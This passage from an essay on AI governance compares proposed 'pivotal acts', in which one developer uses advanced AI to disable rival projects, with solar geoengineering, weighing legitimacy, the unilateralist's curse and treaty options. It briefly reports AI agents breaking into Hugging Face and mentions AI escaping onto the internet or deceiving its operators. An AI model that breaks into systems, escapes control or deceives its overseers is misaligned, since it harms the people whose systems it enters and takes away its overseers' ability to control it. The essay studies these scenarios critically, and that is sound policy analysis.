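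Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, argued about what the pivotal act should be in an online conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky said that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few actors had AGI, and somebody would have to "flip the gameboard" during that time. Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than having AI design microscopic machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

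Ngo thought that an AI trained to answer questions or prove theorems might become far better than people at it without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much different skills have in common, and that nobody can build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones. He agreed that a shallow system might prove a hard theorem, and said that if a pivotal act needed nothing more, it would be the obvious thing to work on.

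### Critch's objection

Critch argues that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Somebody may have to stop the dangerous projects, but it need not be the first company to build AGI, and that company's AGI need not be used. Before building AGI, the company will probably have developed other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and who can then help bring in regulation.

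Events in 2026 give this some support. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported widespread alarm inside and outside the labs and a push for the government to step in. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But people were persuaded by an accident, not a planned demonstration, and the companies were still racing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes developers who want, or say they want, to slow down but cannot because the others would overtake them. The premise that collective action is failing still fits the companies' behavior, but it is a less safe prediction than it was in 2022.

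Critch also expects a plan for a pivotal act to do harm long before anyone carries it out. The company would have to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. As the team grew, its members would start to distrust one another. People who left would take news of the plan with them. Rivals would then have more reason to race, since the winner might dismantle them, and they might fear for their physical safety. If the company got its powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could shut it down or prepare a defence.

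Something similar could happen between countries. Patell and Guest warn that a government that feared for its country's survival might be tempted to start a preventive conflict before a rival acquired powerful AI. Nobody has directly tested Critch's predictions about companies, and Critch wrote in 2022 that the leading labs did not seem to hold such plans. Still, a rival can start preparing for an attack just because it expects one.

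Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. For example, one company could design devices that disable runaway AI hardware with electromagnetic pulses, others could build them, and several states could install them in their own territories. Critch agrees that humanity should have such devices for emergencies, but does not want AGI developers to plan them. A pivotal process takes more coordination than a pivotal act, but it can proceed piece by piece, without one project changing the whole world at once.

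One defender of pivotal acts replied that "safer" can mean either that a lab is less likely to cause a disaster itself or that a disaster is less likely overall. A lab that renounces pivotal acts is safer in the first sense but may not be in the second. Similarly, when the American drug regulator restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests might do, but the lack of testing led to much more harm overall. The defender also worried that each extra institution would slow down the most careful projects, which would probably already be behind the reckless ones.

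The distinction is a good one, and it refutes the idea that a lab has done enough if it avoids causing a disaster itself. It answers Critch less well, because he argues that the plan would lead to racing and fear that make other people more likely to cause a disaster. To answer him, the defender would have to show that a pivotal act prevents more harm than the expectation of it provokes.

The two sides also disagree about how likely it is that a pivotal act would be needed. The defender argued that even a 10 per cent chance would be enough reason not to make the subject taboo. Another participant put the chance at about 2 to 5 per cent, and thought that talk of pivotal acts led people to overlook smaller changes that might add up. These numbers reflect different expectations about AI. Someone who expects a sudden leap in ability will see little use in gradual reforms.

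### From pivotal acts to treaties

Some people who argued for pivotal acts now favour international agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, changed its strategy in 2023. According to its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it now seeks an agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understands such systems far better. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", as The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports.

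MIRI's stated reasons differ from Critch's. It had come to think that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and a pivotal act needs an AI that its operators can trust with enormous power. It also thought that ChatGPT had made the public and policymakers more willing to take the danger seriously. So MIRI came to expect less of a single actor and to think governments might do more together, though it still considered the danger about as great as before.

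A treaty would have to be drastic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that it must limit both computing power and research on algorithms, because progress in either could make up for limits on the other. If algorithms kept improving, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers merging the competing efforts into one global project, which could balance development against safety without fear of being overtaken. The project might need unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any single member state. Like a pivotal act, either plan would stop people from building what they want to build, but many governments would have agreed to it.

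### Lesser evils and emergencies

Much of this argument appeared earlier in the debate over geoengineering. In a 2006 article that revived interest in SAI, the Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen called efforts to cut emissions "grossly unsuccessful". He thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but saw little reason to expect it.

Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the reasoning that grew out of this. If the world keeps failing to cut emissions, people some decades from now may have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering, which is also bad but less so. Geoengineering will be an option only if scientists start serious research soon, so they should start. This argument supports preparing to act, which is a weaker conclusion than that of the argument for a pivotal act.

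The philosopher Gardiner does not dispute that the world has done badly on emissions, which rose by almost 30 per cent globally between 1990 and 2005. But Gardiner thinks the argument assumes too much and leaves too much unexplained about what it means to choose an evil. The argument is also suspect because it comes from people in rich countries, who benefit from high emissions and can pass the harms on to the poor and to later generations. They are therefore likely to be uncritical of any argument that excuses them, which Gardiner calls moral corruption. Big research projects can also gather momentum, because they create institutions whose job is to promote them.

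A related argument is that desperate countries would be right to geoengineer, and that rich countries should help them by doing the research. Gardiner (2013), in *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering*, finds two versions of this argument unconvincing. Gardiner adds that even if desperate countries would be justified, looking only at justification hides other ethical concerns, such as whether somebody made them desperate. An AI company that says it must win because its rivals are reckless invites a similar suspicion, since it gains from the race and helps to keep it going. The company may still be right about its rivals, but outsiders have good reason to check its estimates.

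Others have defended SAI as a backup for a climate emergency. In *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015) reviewed the likely emergencies and found few that SAI could deal with. Large ice sheets change slowly and may give no reliable warning, so the change might be irreversible by the time anyone noticed it. A monsoon can shift quickly, but only one region is affected, while SAI alters the climate everywhere and could make the rains worse. The operators would also have to choose the dose using the same climate models that had failed to predict the emergency.

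Sillmann and colleagues also argue that emergencies are declared rather than discovered. Evidence already suggested that warm seas had tipped the West Antarctic ice sheet into decline over the previous 20 years, yet nobody had declared an emergency. A declaration depends on values and interests as well as facts, and it can be used to suspend normal politics. If a government used SAI to prevent an emergency, it would be hard not to compare this with pre-emptive war. Joshua Horton, a co-author of the article, made a related argument that year in a paper he wrote alone, *The emergency framing of solar geoengineering* (Horton 2015), which called the scientific evidence for such emergencies "contested and unsettled".

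The objection that SAI may be unable to repair an ice sheet that has already tipped does not carry over to AI, because a pivotal act is meant to work before the catastrophe begins. Declaring an emergency would be a problem with AI too. A developer would find it hard to know that somebody was only a few months from building a catastrophic AI, and its own right to act would depend on the emergency it declared. And if the usual safety tests had failed to foresee the danger, they would be a poor reason to trust the AI that was supposed to end it.

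### Failing politics and well-behaved politics

In *How to Argue About Solar Geoengineering*, Britta Clark of Harvard argues that both sides of the debate change their assumptions about politics partway through. Defenders of research on SAI think the world may need it because they expect governments to fail at cutting emissions, yet they often expect the same governments to use SAI responsibly and keep cutting emissions. Critics tend to make the opposite mistake. In 2022 more than 60 academics signed a letter supporting an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They argued that the current world order seemed unfit to agree on fair control of the technology, but that it could decarbonise if it took the right steps.

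Clark accepts only some charges of inconsistency. Horton and David Keith had argued that SAI might help the global poor. The philosopher Marion Hourdequin objected that rich countries that would not cut emissions for the poor's sake would be unlikely to use SAI for their sake. Clark replies that Horton and Keith assumed only that rich countries would act for themselves and that the poor might benefit as a by-product. But if rich countries are consistently selfish, they may also cut emissions more slowly once SAI hides some of the damage. Clark therefore suggests consistently assuming that powerful actors will pursue what they take to be their own interests. The choice is then between too little mitigation without SAI and probably even less mitigation with SAI, which would relieve some of the harm.

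The charge fits the simplest version of the pivotal-act argument very well. That version assumes that rival developers are reckless and governments cannot cooperate, yet the company that wins the race is careful, has loyal staff and uses its power only to end the danger. Being first does not make a company more trustworthy than its rivals, and if anything, a race favours companies that take fewer precautions.

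A defender of acting alone could borrow Horton and Keith's reply. Even a selfish company does not want its own staff to be killed by a rival's AI, so it might save everyone as a by-product of saving itself. This explains why the company would want to stop its rivals, but not why it would be competent to do so or what it would do with its power afterwards. The charge applies less to Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic about the would-be rescuers as about everyone else.

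In Critch's account, outsiders respond sensibly when a company shows them a dangerous capability, but rivals respond with fear when they learn of a plan for a pivotal act. People may well react differently to warnings and threats, but Critch needs to defend that claim. Supporters of a treaty similarly need to explain why governments that have let the race continue would stop it.

Clark's other examples help show what such a defence would involve. In them, ten people are building a dam against a flood and five stop working. If the five only drink coffee, the others can finish the dam with more effort, but if the five steal the materials at night, the others would do better to prepare for the flood. A slowdown in AI could likewise last even if some countries did nothing to help, but perhaps not if one raced ahead in secret.

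Clark also points out that a fossil fuel executive cannot argue from the premise that fossil fuel executives will behave badly, because the executive helps make it true. The head of an AI company who says that somebody will build dangerous AI anyway is in nearly the same position. The prediction may be correct, but the company's own actions partly determine whether it comes true.

If the assumptions are applied consistently, the alternative to a pivotal act is a world that coordinates badly. Companies planning pivotal acts would probably make coordination worse, but one such act might end the danger. Whether that chance justifies the worse coordination depends largely on how likely the act is to work, and MIRI lost confidence that it would.

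### The unilateralist's curse

Acting alone can be dangerous even when every actor is competent and wants only what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that if each such actor follows its own judgement, somebody will act too often. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries are able to cool the planet with sulphate. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The most optimistic country therefore decides for everyone, and its judgement is also the one most likely to be too optimistic.

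Suppose an act would in fact do harm, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly thinking it would do good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For five actors who each have a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong, this comes to:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

With twenty such actors the chance is 88 per cent, and with two it is 19 per cent. The two-actor case matters for SAI because perhaps only the United States and China could deploy it against strong opposition.

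If the actors' errors are correlated, the risk falls. Five governments that all relied on the same climate model might be right or wrong together. The chance of a mistaken act would then stay at 10 per cent. If they judged together half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 25 per cent. But shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. A majority vote among five independent judges would approve the harmful act less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas a vote among five who always agreed would approve it 10 per cent of the time.

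An actor can also learn from the fact that nobody else has acted. Suppose the act is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of the five actors judges it correctly 90 per cent of the time. One thinks it is good. If the other four would have acted had they agreed, they must all think it is bad. Given their views, the chance that it is good falls to about 1 in 730, so the actor who thinks it is good should hold back too.

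*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains that this reasoning undermines itself if everyone follows it. If all five would hold back whatever they thought, their inaction carries no information, and each has a reason to trust its own judgement again. In one stable solution, an actor with a favourable view acts only some of the time, at random, and less often when there are more actors. The chance of a mistaken act then levels off as the number of actors grows, instead of approaching certainty. The level depends on how accurate the actors are and how bad each kind of mistake would be. It can still be high, and voting works much better.

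Other actors' inaction is informative only if they could have acted. A government with aircraft ready to fly can consider why other governments with such aircraft haven't used them. The first company with an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act might have no one to compare itself with, since no one else would have the option yet. It could still ask what others thought, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information or deferring to a group decision where possible. They admit that a general rule of deference would have required Galileo to obey the Church.

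The same arithmetic can support the case for a pivotal act. If ten projects could each build a catastrophic AI, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 65 per cent. A successful pivotal act would remove that risk, and a treaty might too. But a treaty that needs every state's consent is subject to the curse in reverse, because one mistaken refusal would block it.

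## Who may decide for everyone

If lone actors are too quick to go ahead and treaties that require unanimity are too easy to block, somebody needs the authority to decide without everyone's agreement. Governments already have such authority over many things. A city can put fluoride in the water even if some residents object, and few people think each objector should have a veto. The question of legitimacy is whether anyone has similar authority over the planet's temperature or over every AI project in the world.

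### A right to decide

An actor is legitimate if it has a right to decide and the people bound by its decisions have reason to accept that right, whether or not they like the decisions. For example, voters whose party loses an election normally have reason to accept the new government's authority, even if they think its policies are foolish.

A decision can be correct without being legitimate. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*, give the example of a legislature whose rules require half the members to be present. If only a third turn up and vote, their decision is illegitimate even if it is wise. Legitimacy is also different from legality. A government could follow every proper step in stripping an ethnic minority of its civil rights, and the decision would still be illegitimate. Obedience doesn't establish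 legitimacy either, since people may comply out of fear, or may sincerely believe in a ruler who has no right to rule. Political philosophers call the right to rule "normative" legitimacy and people's belief in that right "descriptive" legitimacy, which is the only one of the two that a poll can measure.

Fair procedure and good results both matter to legitimacy, but neither is identical to it. Suppose a company secretly uses its AI to disable every other advanced AI project in one night. One of those projects would have killed everyone within a year, so the company has saved about eight billion people. Judged by its results, this is one of the best things anyone has ever done, but the procedure is indefensible because the company gave no one a hearing, including the owners of the projects it disabled.

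Legitimacy is harder to judge. People have good reason to be glad the company acted, but it is hard to see what reason they had that night to accept its right to decide. A company that was mistaken about the danger, or that just wanted a monopoly, would have looked the same to an outsider. If success alone gave the company the right, nobody could have known who had it until afterwards. Being correct once would also not entitle the company to decide who could restart their research, or when.

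A fair procedure would not settle whether an act is justified either. A worldwide referendum might narrowly approve an act that ruined one region. And if a threat would kill everyone before a vote could be held, insisting on the vote would mean letting them die. An act can therefore be justified, at least in principle, even if the actor had no right to decide on it.

### Whether democracies could control the climate

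Geoengineering scholars have argued over whether democratic institutions could control SAI, even if governments cooperated. *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix* (Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues, 2013) argues that it would be very hard. The paper draws on the political theorist Langdon Winner, who held that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular way of organising society. The atomic bomb is such a technology, because it needs a central chain of command and a lot of surveillance, and both can spread into the rest of political life.

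They argue for treating SAI in the same way partly because of uncertainty. When governments restricted CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, research had already made that side effect fairly clear. SAI's intended effect is itself global, slow to appear and visible only in statistics. People would argue over what caused unusual storms. Compensating the people harmed would require a computer model of the weather they would have had without SAI, and that model would be just as open to dispute.

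Another problem is that solar geoengineering would cool the whole planet, so nobody could opt out. A small group of experts would run the system, and few other people would understand it. Szerszynski and colleagues think such a system would suit a centralised, autocratic world government.

Szerszynski and colleagues also doubt that the public could give meaningful consent in advance, because a programme that began as climate protection might later serve military or commercial goals. People variously described the 2012 dumping of 110 tonnes of iron sulphate into the sea off Canada as geoengineering, ocean restoration and salmon enhancement. Szerszynski and colleagues expect business interests to get involved early. In 2011 a British project called SPICE abandoned a trial of equipment for delivering particles, partly because of a patent application involving a member of its team.

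Horton, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) reject this argument in *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy*. They reply that a technology's political effects depend on how people design and govern it, and that nobody has made those choices for SAI. They also accuse their opponents of measuring SAI against an ideal of equal, highly engaged citizens that no country meets. They argue that the fair comparison is between two equally imperfect worlds, one with SAI and one without.

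Horton and colleagues' best point is that democracies do not let people opt out of individual policies. If a factory's owners could exempt themselves from a rule against pollution, the pollution would continue. Horton and colleagues also offer practical answers to some of the other worries. A compensation fund could pay for damage without proving what caused it, and regulators could go by the amount and location of the material released instead of the operator's intentions. Experts can advise without taking over, as when independent commissions recommended which American military bases to close but Congress made the final decision.

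These examples show that democratic control of SAI is possible. Horton and colleagues do not claim that it is likely, and they largely agree with their opponents about unilateral deployment. They call unilateral deployment a threat to democracy because it could deny people and states any meaningful part in decisions that greatly affect them. They also think that deploying SAI hastily in an emergency could seriously threaten democratic norms. A pivotal act would usually be both unilateral and an emergency measure.

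Winner's description may fit a pivotal act better than it fits SAI. Horton and colleagues suggest that many loosely coordinated actors could each release some of the aerosol, with no central control. Stopping every dangerous AI project would require someone to find them all and keep watching for new ones, which is much closer to the surveillance Winner associated with the bomb. But people could still choose who watches and who gives the order, so the reply about design choices applies here too.

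### Conditions for a legitimate decision

Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer compare SAI experiments with medical research, where a patient can refuse to join a drug trial without stopping anyone else from joining. An SAI experiment large enough to alter the climate would involve everyone, so researchers could never run one if they needed each person's informed consent. Morrow and colleagues therefore propose that a legitimate international institution should decide on people's behalf, arguing that legitimacy plays the role in collective decisions that consent plays in individual ones.

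Morrow and colleagues take their conditions from Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, who developed them for global institutions in general. The institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in violating human rights, must keep to its stated mission and must do more good than any feasible alternative. Outsiders must also be able to understand what it is doing, challenge it and penalise it if it fails. Morrow and colleagues add that the larger undemocratic states would also have to agree, because so many people live in them. They also think full deployment may need stricter conditions than an experiment.

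They consider transparency and accountability the most important conditions. Even if the UN General Assembly voted unanimously to hand control to a body of benevolent experts, that body would be illegitimate without an effective way for the public to monitor and sanction the experts. As with a benevolent dictatorship, the reason is that it could so easily abuse its power. This example is a problem for anyone who defends a pivotal act on the grounds that the right people would carry it out.

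Callies (2019), in *How to legitimately govern geoengineering*, proposes similar conditions but emphasises fairness more. An institution should reduce climate injustice overall, whether by developing geoengineering or by banning it. Everyone with a legitimate claim to take part should be able to do so and have some influence on the outcome, perhaps through votes or speaking time. Francis and Lenzi (2026) argue that fairness should also include recognition, meaning that marginalised groups are treated as equals in the discussion, and that this should apply even to decisions about research.

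Callies leaves the exact criteria for the international community to settle through discussion. That seems right in spirit, but somebody would first have to decide who could join the discussion, which is one of the things the criteria are supposed to settle.

Four practical tests follow from these accounts. The first two are publicity and a voice for the people affected. The third is compensation, since an institution can hardly share burdens fairly if it leaves the losers with nothing. The fourth is a power to stop the action, because consent isn't ongoing if nobody can withdraw it. The table applies these tests to three actors that might use AI to shut down dangerous projects.

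| Test | Company | State | Coalition of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | It would probably have to hide its plan from rivals and regulators | It can pass a public law, though it may classify the details | Members have to tell one another, and can publish their treaty |
| Voice | Directors and investors, perhaps staff | Its own citizens if it is a democracy, but no foreigners | Citizens of democratic members, but nobody outside the coalition |
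| Compensation | The damage could easily exceed what it owns | It can raise taxes to pay, but foreigners may be unable to make it do so | Members can pay into a common fund |
| Power to stop | Its government, if officials find out in time | Its courts and legislature | Members, if the treaty lets them suspend action or withdraw their part of it |

The company does worst on every test. The coalition does best, but how well depends on its members. An agreement between the United States and China alone would leave out nearly four-fifths of the world's people and lack the consent of most democratic states. A broader coalition would have a better claim to decide for everyone but would take longer to form and find it harder to act quickly.

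### Who should hold the off switch

Critch, who argues against pivotal acts, wants humanity to have devices for disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but does not want AI developers to plan them. The emergency might be an AI escaping onto the internet or a country developing AI recklessly.

A fire brigade may break down a door without asking the owner. People accept this partly because the brigade works under public rules, answers to a public authority and gains nothing from the damage. A developer that disabled its competitors would gain a monopoly and would itself decide whether there was an emergency. It would also be relying on an AI that might be deceiving it.

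If only the leading developer has an AI that can find and stop dangerous projects, a public body cannot stop them without that developer's help. But the developer can supply the tools without deciding when to use them, much as an arms manufacturer sells weapons to a government without gaining the right to declare war. The arrangement would fail if the public body were slow or corrupt. A government with this power might also use it against a company it disliked, and there are now real grounds for that worry.

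### Who decides about AI releases now

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on advanced AI that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models before their release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request.

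The order does not require developers to have a licence. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required one without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. Others think the administration has created a licensing system anyway. FAI called the arrangement involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary "in name only". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also treats it as licensing in practice.

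Anthropic's compliance does not show that the government's decision was legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary" and criticised the government for intervening after the release. It also noted that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The company and its regulator thus agree that the power should exist, and the dispute is over the rules for using it. Axios' *AI+ Government* described those rules as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

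The administration says it finished the framework on August 1, but it has not published it. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who has access to it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to find out what the framework contains, which companies are taking part and what legal authority it has (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration has not met the publicity test, which is the easiest of the four for a government to pass.

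Congress could put the power on a firmer basis. Its members had proposed three serious bills by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None would override stronger state laws. A statute would bring public rules and a debate among elected representatives, but would give foreigners no say. The power to block an American company's product is also far narrower than a power to shut down AI projects in other countries.

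In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing. The government would place evaluators inside the labs and could block risky training. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

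Safety advocates had criticised Anthropic a month earlier for nearly the opposite reason. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, examined a leaked draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had joined other organisations in urging the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

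Sacks and the safety advocates disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both distrust a company that helps to write them. Their distrust is reasonable, but it does not make the proposals wrong. An interested party can suggest a good law as long as others are free to amend or reject it. Amodei's plan would also give the government the power to block training, which is roughly in line with Critch's argument.

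### Whether a secret act could be legitimate

A forcible pivotal act seems to need secrecy, because targets who knew it was coming could hide their hardware or strike first. In 1795, the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a plan is unjust if it affects other people's rights and would fail once they knew of it, because they would all resist. An overnight raid on every rival AI project would clearly be unjust by this test.

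Kant's test looks too strict, however. The police keep the target and timing of a search secret, because a suspect who knew would destroy the evidence. But the law that sets out when they may search is public, a judge usually has to approve the warrant, and a court can review the search afterwards.

A state or coalition could treat emergency shutdowns similarly. It could publish the conditions for acting, such as a developer exceeding an agreed limit on computing power and refusing inspection. It could also name the body that would decide and the court that would review the decision, while keeping the method and date secret. It would lose some surprise, and a determined developer might learn to stay just below the limit, but others might obey the limit because they knew what would happen if they broke it.

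A company cannot pass a law that gives it authority over its competitors, and if it announced that it was ready to disable them, its own government would probably step in. So it would have to hide the plan from the officials who could forbid it as well as from its rivals. An actor can keep the date of a shutdown secret and still act legitimately, but not if it hides the fact that it has claimed the power to order one.

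### Approval afterwards

A defender of the overnight raid might admit that the company had no right to act when it did, but say that people could approve the act later. This happens in politics. In 1861, early in the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention, without asking Congress. Congress authorised the suspension in 1863.

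Approval after the fact counts only if the people giving it could have refused. Congress could have refused to approve what Lincoln had done, and voters could have removed him in 1864. After a pivotal act, the public might depend for its safety on the company it was judging, and that company would have an AI far more persuasive than any politician. Even if voters condemned the act, they would struggle to undo it.

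A later vote on the act would also be biased, because only survivors could take part. Suppose the act had a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone. It would be a terrible gamble unless the alternative was worse, but people would be alive to vote on it only if it had gone well. Their gratitude would be weak evidence that the risk had been worth taking. The prospect of approval does not help anyone decide beforehand either, because the actor has to predict it using the same judgement that other people have reason to doubt.

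### Survival first

The other defence is that legitimacy matters less than staying alive. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, argues that people ought to geoengineer if they really are forced to choose between a catastrophe and geoengineering that would do less harm. Gardiner, to whom Freiman is replying, holds that it might still be wrong. Freiman also mentions the philosopher Eric Mack's example of someone freezing to death, who may break into an empty cabin but has to compensate its owner. Similarly, an emergency might permit geoengineering if those who benefit compensate those it harms.

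This defence would be hard to reject if extinction were nearly certain and no public authority could act in time, because few people would rather die than be rescued without being consulted. But the cabin is an easier case, because the traveller knows that the cold is deadly, that nobody is inside and that the damage is a broken lock. In the AI case, experts disagree about how likely extinction is, the owners of the other projects might fight back, and nobody could compensate the victims of a nuclear war.

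The traveller also gains very little, because the cabin still belongs to its owner and the traveller has to leave when the storm ends. Likewise, a company that had stopped every dangerous AI project to save humanity would have to hand control to a public authority as soon as one could take over, pay for the damage and let a court judge what it had done. A company could commit to this in advance, which would be some evidence that it wanted to end the danger rather than to rule. But the commitment would mean little unless somebody else was strong enough to enforce it.

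## How others would respond

Governments that objected to one country's SAI programme could deny that country airbases, impose sanctions on it or attack its computers. They might also try to counteract the cooling. An AI developer's rivals would have some of the same options, but perhaps only until the AI was ready.

### Cancelling the cooling

Counter-geoengineering means using technical measures to undo another actor's solar geoengineering. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) was the first detailed study of it. The paper excludes shooting down the other actor's aircraft, which it classes as military action.

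One method, called countervailing, is to add enough warming to balance the cooling. The most obvious way is to release powerful greenhouse gases, but most of these last too long. Sulphur hexafluoride stays in the air for more than 3,000 years, so large-scale use would keep warming the planet long after the dispute had ended. Difluoromethane, a refrigerant, looks more suitable because it lasts about five years and does little harm to the ozone layer.

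Even five years is long compared with sulphate. Suppose both sides stop on the same day, and the sulphate has a lifetime of one year. The fractions left after two years are:

sulphate: e^(−2/1) ≈ 0.14

difluoromethane: e^(−2/5) ≈ 0.67

The planet would have lost most of its shade but kept two-thirds of the extra gas, which would make a termination shock worse.

Parker and colleagues also consider tiny engineered particles with a metal coating less than 10 nanometres thick. Sunlight would pass through them, but they would reflect infrared back towards the ground, as the coating on an energy-saving window does. They could trap more heat per tonne than the gases, and designers could choose more freely how long they lasted. Some designs would rise by themselves, so ordinary aircraft could release them at lower altitudes. A preliminary analysis suggests that some might be fairly cheap to make.

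Countervailing with a greenhouse gas could restore the temperature without restoring the climate, because the gas would not reverse the dimming of sunlight that reduces rainfall under SAI. A country might not recover its former rainfall even if it paid for a lot of warming.

The other method is neutralising the particles, either by removing them or by making them ineffective. Aircraft could spray an alkaline substance that reacts with the sulphuric acid, though this would help only if the resulting salt reflected less sunlight or fell out sooner. They could also release fine filaments that make the droplets clump together and fall faster. This might work best in the dense plume behind a delivery aircraft, before the wind spreads it out. But the opponent would then have to fly close behind another country's aircraft, which that country's air force might not tolerate.

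Parker and colleagues think neutralising the intervention would be a better strategy than deliberately heating the planet to offset it. Neutralising could cancel it exactly, would leave less room for miscalculation and would look less hostile. But a neutralising agent has to suit the particles it is meant to remove, while added warming can offset any kind of solar geoengineering.

A threat to do either would influence the deployer only if it were credible. Counter-geoengineering would have to cost much less than the damage the opponent expects from SAI, although it could cost far more than SAI itself. Its side effects on health and the environment would have to be tolerable, and the agent should not last much longer than the particles it counters. Nobody has shown that any agent meets all three conditions, and neither form of counter-geoengineering exists yet.

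A state that did have a suitable agent would nearly have a veto over SAI. It could, for example, block any cooling until the deployer had cut its emissions. But it could also block a programme that nearly every other country wanted, or demand concessions for letting it go ahead.

### Cooperation or a climate clash

Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, asked whether such a veto would bring countries to the negotiating table. In their main model there are two countries, and A wants more cooling than B. A country's loss depends on how far the temperature is from the one it wants and on how much cooling or warming it produces itself:

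loss = (b/2) × (cooling it gets − cooling it wants)² + (c/2) × (its own intervention)²

They estimated b at $17.95 billion and c at $8.35 billion per degree squared, and assumed that the two countries want 2.1°C of cooling on average. Before acting, the countries can agree on a joint programme that minimises their combined loss, or on a moratorium that forbids both cooling and warming. A treaty takes effect only if both prefer it to what would happen without one.

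Suppose A wants 2.8°C of cooling and B wants 1.4°C. If neither can add warming, A cools by 1.9°C and B does nothing. If B can add warming, it does, and A responds by cooling more. Heyen and colleagues call the result a climate clash. A cools by 2.4°C and B warms by 0.7°C, so the planet cools by 1.7°C. The table gives the losses in billions of dollars, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Outcome | A's loss | B's loss |
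|---|---|---|
| A cools alone | 22.3 | 2.3 |
| Climate clash | 34.0 | 2.6 |
| Joint programme | 11.3 | 5.8 |

The clash is worse for both A and B than letting A cool alone, and the joint programme has by far the best combined outcome. But B refuses to join because it would have to pay half the bill, whereas in the clash A makes most of the effort and the temperature ends up close to what B wants. If A paid B's share of the joint programme, both would be better off than in the clash. Heyen and colleagues leave such payments out of the model because governments often find them politically unacceptable.

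Whether the countries cooperate depends mainly on how far apart their preferred temperatures are. The next table uses the same estimates to show what happens as that gap grows.

| Gap in preferred temperature | If nobody can counter | If countries can counter |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8°C | Both cool | Both cool |
| 0.8°C to about 2°C | A cools alone | Climate clash |
| About 2°C to 3.6°C | Joint programme | Joint programme |
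| 3.6°C to 4°C | Joint programme | Moratorium |
| Above 4°C | A cools alone | Moratorium |

The countries clash when their disagreement is moderate. When it is large, a clash would be so damaging that both prefer almost any treaty. The treaty may still be a bad one. A moratorium leaves the planet as warm as before, and unless the gap exceeds about 5.8°C, the two countries together do no better under it than if A cooled alone. The moratorium's place in the table also depends on the model's assumption that the countries choose it when both treaties are acceptable but they disagree about which to sign.

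Parker and colleagues had reached a more hopeful result with a simpler game in which A decides first. A knows that B would cancel any cooling, so A never starts. In the model of Heyen and colleagues, both countries choose at the same time and can vary how much they do, so A's best response to B's warming is to cool more. Real governments would probably act partly in turn and partly at the same time, since they would announce plans, watch one another and adjust.

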